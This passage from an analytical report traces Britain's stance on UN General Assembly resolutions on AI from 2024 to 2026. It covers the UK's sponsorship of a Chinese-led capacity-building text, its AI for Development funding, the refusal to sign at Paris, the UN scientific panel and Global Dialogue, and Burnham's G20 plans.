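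The same guidance told officials to avoid "high profile decisions on issues of domestic political sensitivity". Adding Britain's name to a Chinese text in the last week of a campaign could have been such a decision. The UK did so anyway, which suggests that officials and ministers saw the resolution as routine and didn't expect the parties to disagree over it. This is an inference, because the government has not published the instructions it sent to New York.

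The rules on publicity were stricter. Departments had to stop sending their usual press releases to Members of Parliament, and they could not update social media or blogs that commented on government policy. They could still issue routine factual press notices. A notice about an international meeting had to be "essentially factual", with any comment left to ministers.

The lack of a British statement on 1 July therefore does not show coolness towards the resolution. The election may not fully explain the silence, because no separate written British comment on the March resolution has been found, and no election rules were in force then. In March, though, the British ambassador stood beside Thomas-Greenfield at a news conference, while none of the reports on Fu's remarks mentions a British diplomat with him.

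### Why the UK may have sponsored a Chinese text

No minister or diplomat publicly gave a reason for the UK's sponsorship that week, so the motives have to be inferred.

The UK could easily sponsor the resolution because most of its important phrases were already in the March resolution, which the UK had also sponsored, and the new ones required little. But the wording doesn't explain why the UK chose to add its name. No member was going to ask for a vote, and the UK could have let the text pass without sponsoring it, as 50 states did.

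American support was probably more important. The day after the adoption, Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission, said that the resolution would "further the vision and approach" that the United States had set out in March, according to an agency report carried by the Indian news site LatestLY. He added that his government had worked on it "diligently and in good faith". His remarks suggest that Western sponsors were claiming the Chinese text as a continuation of their own. The legal note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* likewise calls it a "follow-up resolution". American support may also have been partly reciprocal. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) says that China had joined the March resolution "at the last minute", and Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" in July.

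Sponsoring the resolution was also consistent with UK development policy. The UK had welcomed AI capacity-building at Bletchley and, with partners, had launched an aid programme for AI in Africa. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) was responsible for both Britain's diplomats in New York and its aid. A resolution on capacity-building suited both roles and committed the ministry to no new spending.

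Staying off the list would also have been awkward for Britain. It would have been the only G7 member, and the only permanent member of the Security Council, to withhold its name from a resolution about helping poorer countries with AI, and its government had presented AI to the Assembly as a "democratising tool". Still, the consequences can't have been prohibitive, since India, Mexico, Argentina and Lithuania all stayed off the list.

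The argument against signing was that it would help China. Bloomberg described the resolution as "largely symbolic" and part of a "tug of war" with Washington over AI, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that China wants to shape global AI governance to suit its own interests. By signing, Britain helped China gather more sponsors for its resolution than the United States had for its own. But China would have had more than 140 sponsors without the UK, and a British absence would have drawn attention to a disagreement that the resolution's wording hardly justified.

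Of these explanations, the record best supports solidarity with allies, because the whole G7 and 26 of the 27 EU members signed within the same six days. But the list of sponsors doesn't show whether the UK followed the United States, decided independently, or had agreed with the others beforehand to sign together.

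## What the UK said and did about the resolutions afterwards

The clearest British comment on the two resolutions came on 19 December 2024, when James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI held under the US presidency. Labour had won the July election, but Kariuki had stayed in his post.

Kariuki first mentioned the March resolution, as an example of the American "international leadership" for which he thanked Blinken. He turned to the July resolution a little later, when discussing the progress of international cooperation. He said that the Assembly had also adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building, and that both texts had passed by consensus.

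He gave the American text more weight, mentioning it twice and thanking the US government but not China's. Some of this was courtesy, since speakers in the Council customarily thank the presidency. It is probably more telling that he counted the Chinese text as progress at all, with Blinken listening, when he could easily have left it out. He didn't mention that the UK had sponsored both resolutions or discuss the wording of either.

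Most of the speech was about opportunities. Kariuki acknowledged that AI could "escalate conflicts and cause harm", then discussed early warning, emergency planning and peacekeeping. Britain was writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the request of the UN's Department of Peace Operations. On human rights, he pointed out that the UK was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI. He did not mention the extreme risks from frontier AI that had preoccupied ministers in 2023.

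He presented capacity-building as the way to share these opportunities, and said that countries contributing to peace and security should also "aim to narrow digital divides". He was thus arguing for help for poorer countries on security grounds, which suited the Council because it doesn't deal with development for its own sake. As an example, he said the UK had donated £58 million to the AI for Development programme for research labs in six African countries, with more planned for 2025.

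### AI for Development

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, started the programme with Sweden's aid agency in 2020, four years before the resolutions. According to IDRC, the first phase cost 20 million Canadian dollars and paid for three research hubs on AI policy, three university labs and nearly 100 local projects.

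At the Bletchley summit, the UK government announced £80 million of funding together with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners. It wanted to create or expand at least eight labs at African universities, help at least ten countries write sound AI regulation, and bring the benefits of AI to the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages. It also hoped that at least five African countries would become influential in the global debate on AI.

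FCDO's *AI for Development* lists spending on research into policy and governance, postgraduate training, datasets prepared for machine learning, and support for networks of African innovators. The Assembly later encouraged developed countries to take similar steps in the July resolution.

Britain's spending is harder to establish. The programme's website, AI4D, and an FCDO programme document give figures that differ from Kariuki's, mainly because they cover different things.

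| Sum | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £80 million | Joint funding from all partners, announced in November 2023 | UK government |
| £38 million | The partnership between the FCDO and IDRC, announced at the same summit | AI4D |
| £63.6 million, of which £53 million from the FCDO | A five-year second phase in Africa and Asia, launched in 2024 | FCDO |
| £58 million | The UK's donation for labs, as described in December 2024 | Kariuki |

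Kariuki's figure is £5 million higher than the FCDO's share of the second phase, so he may have included British money spent outside that phase. The labs probably did not receive all of the money, since the programme also pays for policy research, datasets and local projects.

The programme was still growing in autumn 2025, when its funders announced an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town during the G20's ministerial meetings in the city. IDRC describes the hub as the twelfth lab in the network and the first to work mainly on policy and governance. It is meant to bring African priorities into the global debate on AI safety, which Britain had largely conducted with other rich countries and a few companies. The UK government also announced a £2.75 million alliance with IDRC and the philanthropic funder Community Jameel to gather evidence on AI's social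 impact. FCDO has since started a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery. Its *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* credits AI for Development with supporting innovation in more than 35 countries.

These announcements came during a period of aid cuts. In February 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Britain would reduce its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027, to pay for defence. AI for Development survived, as its new lab shows, but it isn't clear how much funding it lost, if any, or whether the older labs kept their budgets. The programme also names the American aid agency USAID as a source of additional funding, but the Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

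The UK launched its part of the programme before the United States tabled the March resolution, so the programme can't have been a response to either UN text. The UK was already paying for some capacity-building when it sponsored the two resolutions calling for more.

### The refusal to sign at Paris

The summits that began at Bletchley continued in Paris in February 2025, two months after Kariuki's speech. The UK and the United States both declined to sign the leaders' declaration there. It was the first time in this series of events that the UK had declined to sign an international text on AI.

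In the House of Lords that July, Lord Effingham asked about the refusal. Twycross (2025), the Minister for Gambling and Heritage, replied in a letter dated 24 July. She wrote that the UK "agreed with much of the Leaders' Declaration" and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. But the government felt the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

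Both criticisms could also apply to the resolutions that the UK had sponsored, since neither says who should set the rules for AI and both leave out military uses. If these were sufficient reasons for refusing to sign, the UK should have had doubts about the resolutions as well.

The government may have expected more on security from the summits, which Britain had set up to deal with frontier risks, than from General Assembly resolutions about development. That would reconcile the decisions, and it fits the letter, in which Twycross objects to nothing the declaration says about development.

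Another possible explanation is that Britain was following the United States, which led the March resolution, sponsored the July one and refused to sign in Paris. The UK made the same choice each time. Twycross does not mention the United States. The change of government in London is a less convincing explanation, because Kariuki had spoken favourably of both resolutions on Labour's behalf shortly before the Paris summit.

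Both explanations fit the UK's decisions up to February 2025, so those decisions are not a very good test of which is right. A later UN vote is a better test, because the United States was on the losing side.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

That vote stemmed from the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the compact, states decided to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance. In December, Kariuki cited the compact, along with the British-initiated summits, as a sign of "significant progress". He did not say what the UK had wanted from the negotiations, and no separate British statement on the compact's adoption has been found.

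States needed almost another year to agree on the details. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted on 26 August as Resolution 79/325, set up a panel of 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity for three years. The panel reviews existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe risks but not tell governments what to do about them. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York.

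The Assembly recalled both 2024 resolutions by number in the preamble to Resolution 79/325 and then combined their subjects. The list of topics for the Dialogue begins with safe, secure and trustworthy AI, the central phrase of the March text, and continues with "capacity gaps". Like both earlier texts, the resolution covers only civilian AI. The Secretary-General has to support the new bodies within existing resources.

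Negotiators disagreed about where the Dialogue should lead. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a project on civil society and digital governance, reports that a June 2025 draft envisaged a further Assembly resolution on AI governance. The next draft reduced this to a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only consult governments to reach "common understandings". CADE calls the idea of a further resolution contentious but does not identify the states on each side. The softer outcome would have suited a government that preferred to make its own arrangements on frontier AI, but this does not show that Britain argued for it.

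The EU's representative told the Assembly, when speaking about the resolution, that the panel and Dialogue would help build members' capacity on AI, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. No British statement on the resolution has been found.

Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy had an opportunity to comment four weeks later, when he spoke at another Security Council meeting on AI on 24 September 2025. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, he told the Council that "superintelligence is on the horizon" and warned of new chemical and biological weapons within reach of people who would use them. He also feared that AI could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation between states. He called for "resilience", which he said meant learning to use the tools and building them safely into society.

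Lammy looked mainly to Britain for the institutions to do this. He named the AI Security Institute, the government body that succeeded Dowden's Frontier AI Taskforce and tests advanced models. He also named the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is in the UK. He did not mention the 2024 resolutions, the new UN panel or capacity-building. The Council's subject was peace and security, so these omissions prove little on their own. However, Kariuki had mentioned capacity-building and both resolutions in the same chamber nine months earlier, and the UN formally launched its Dialogue the day after Lammy spoke.

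During that Assembly session, the Secretary-General presented a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building (IISD, 2025). This may be separate from the broader report on the challenges facing developing countries that states had requested in the July resolution. No British response to either report has been found.

The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, and this time a member asked for a vote. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Britain therefore either voted in favour or did not vote. It very likely voted in favour, because an Associated Press report in The Republic says that America's allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere did so, though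 the report does not name the UK.

Even if Britain did not vote, it declined to join the United States in opposing the panel, which weakens the idea that it simply follows Washington on AI at the UN. But supporting the panel was a fairly easy way to differ, because the panel has no power over governments or companies and its work resembles that of the safety report Britain already hosts. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the safety report, also became one of the panel's co-chairs.

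### The Lords exchange and the Geneva Dialogue

A minister took questions on global AI governance in the House of Lords on 23 June 2026, two weeks before the first full Dialogue. According to the Lords proceedings, she listed the UN, after the summit series and the G7, among the places where Britain worked on AI. She described the aim as "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI, which is close to the language of the March resolution but omits "safe".

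One member asked whether the UK should now champion binding international obligations, since voluntary commitments had "clearly failed". The minister did not take up the suggestion, but said that the Council of Europe's convention created no new human rights obligations and gave each country wide discretion, which suited Britain's sector-by-sector regulation. A bishop then asked whether Britain would press at Geneva for common standards to show where digital content comes from, a subject that the March resolution also covers. The minister replied that Britain would share its best practice through such dialogues, so that global standards could be "based on the approach we are taking here in the UK".

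The minister did not mention either of the 2024 resolutions, or help for developing countries. The questions about access to AI were about Britain's own access. One peer asked how the country would keep access to the best models after the United States had restricted foreigners' use of some of them, and she pointed to British investment in hardware, computing power and home-grown AI companies. The July resolution had been driven by worry about depending on technology controlled elsewhere, and Britain, one of its richer sponsors, now had the same worry.

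The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Recurring themes included bridging AI divides and strengthening capacity. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the gap disadvantages "middle powers" as well as developing countries, because advanced chips, computing power and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China.

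The EU published its statement to the meeting as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (European Union, 2026). No British equivalent has come to light. Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper was in the news the day the Dialogue opened over her call for global rules on AI and her warning against waiting for a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima before acting (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). Her argument was about security, while much of the discussion in Geneva was about access.

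### The autumn 2026 session

By the time the Assembly's next annual session opened in September, Andy Burnham had become prime minister and Ed Miliband foreign secretary. Much of Burnham's first speech to the Assembly, on 22 September, was about frontier AI. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He also said governments should heed warnings from inside the industry about a threat to humanity's existence.

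This goal was more ambitious than anything the UK had endorsed in the 2024 resolutions, but Burnham wanted to pursue it through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, rather than the General Assembly. In *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he compared the task to the global financial crisis, when Britain had "brought together the world's leading economies". The G20 is broader than the G7, and its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. But most developing countries have no seat of their own, and African states other than South Africa take part only through the African Union.

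The speech put Burnham at odds with Donald Trump, who had told the Assembly a few hours earlier that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Yet the UK stayed out of a plan for global rules led by Norway and Finland and supported by more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, called these countries Britain's "natural allies" and urged Burnham to join them. He thought the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Burnham replied that the G20 plan would bring such initiatives together.

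Jones's explanation is plausible, and it would also help account for the refusal in Paris. But it doesn't account for everything, since a government intent on avoiding any disagreement with Trump would be unlikely to have called for global standards on the same day. Britain seems more willing to disagree with the United States in speeches, and over a scientific panel, than to join a group of countries writing rules without the Americans.

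The next day Miliband spoke at a Security Council meeting that the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), he said that governments must ensure AI is safe and its makers are transparent, and must get better at preventing accidents. He argued that countries could gain AI's enormous benefits only with regulation in place.

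British diplomats repeated the G20 plan in the Assembly's committees. On 3 November, Thicknesse told the Fourth Committee that AI would spread disinformation faster and make it harder to detect, and promised to put AI "at the heart of the UK's G20 Presidency" (*The UK is deeply concerned by the growing threats to information integrity*, 2026).

Guterres wanted UN bodies to do more of this work. He told the Security Council on 24 November that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods for checking risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

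Six days later Burnham set out a similar programme for the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announces his plan for a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the leaders' summit. It would have four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. Dowden had hoped in 2023 that the institute's predecessor would do the same. The offer is a form of capacity-building, though for testing frontier models rather than building or using AI. The announcement does not mention the General Assembly, the panel or the Dialogue.
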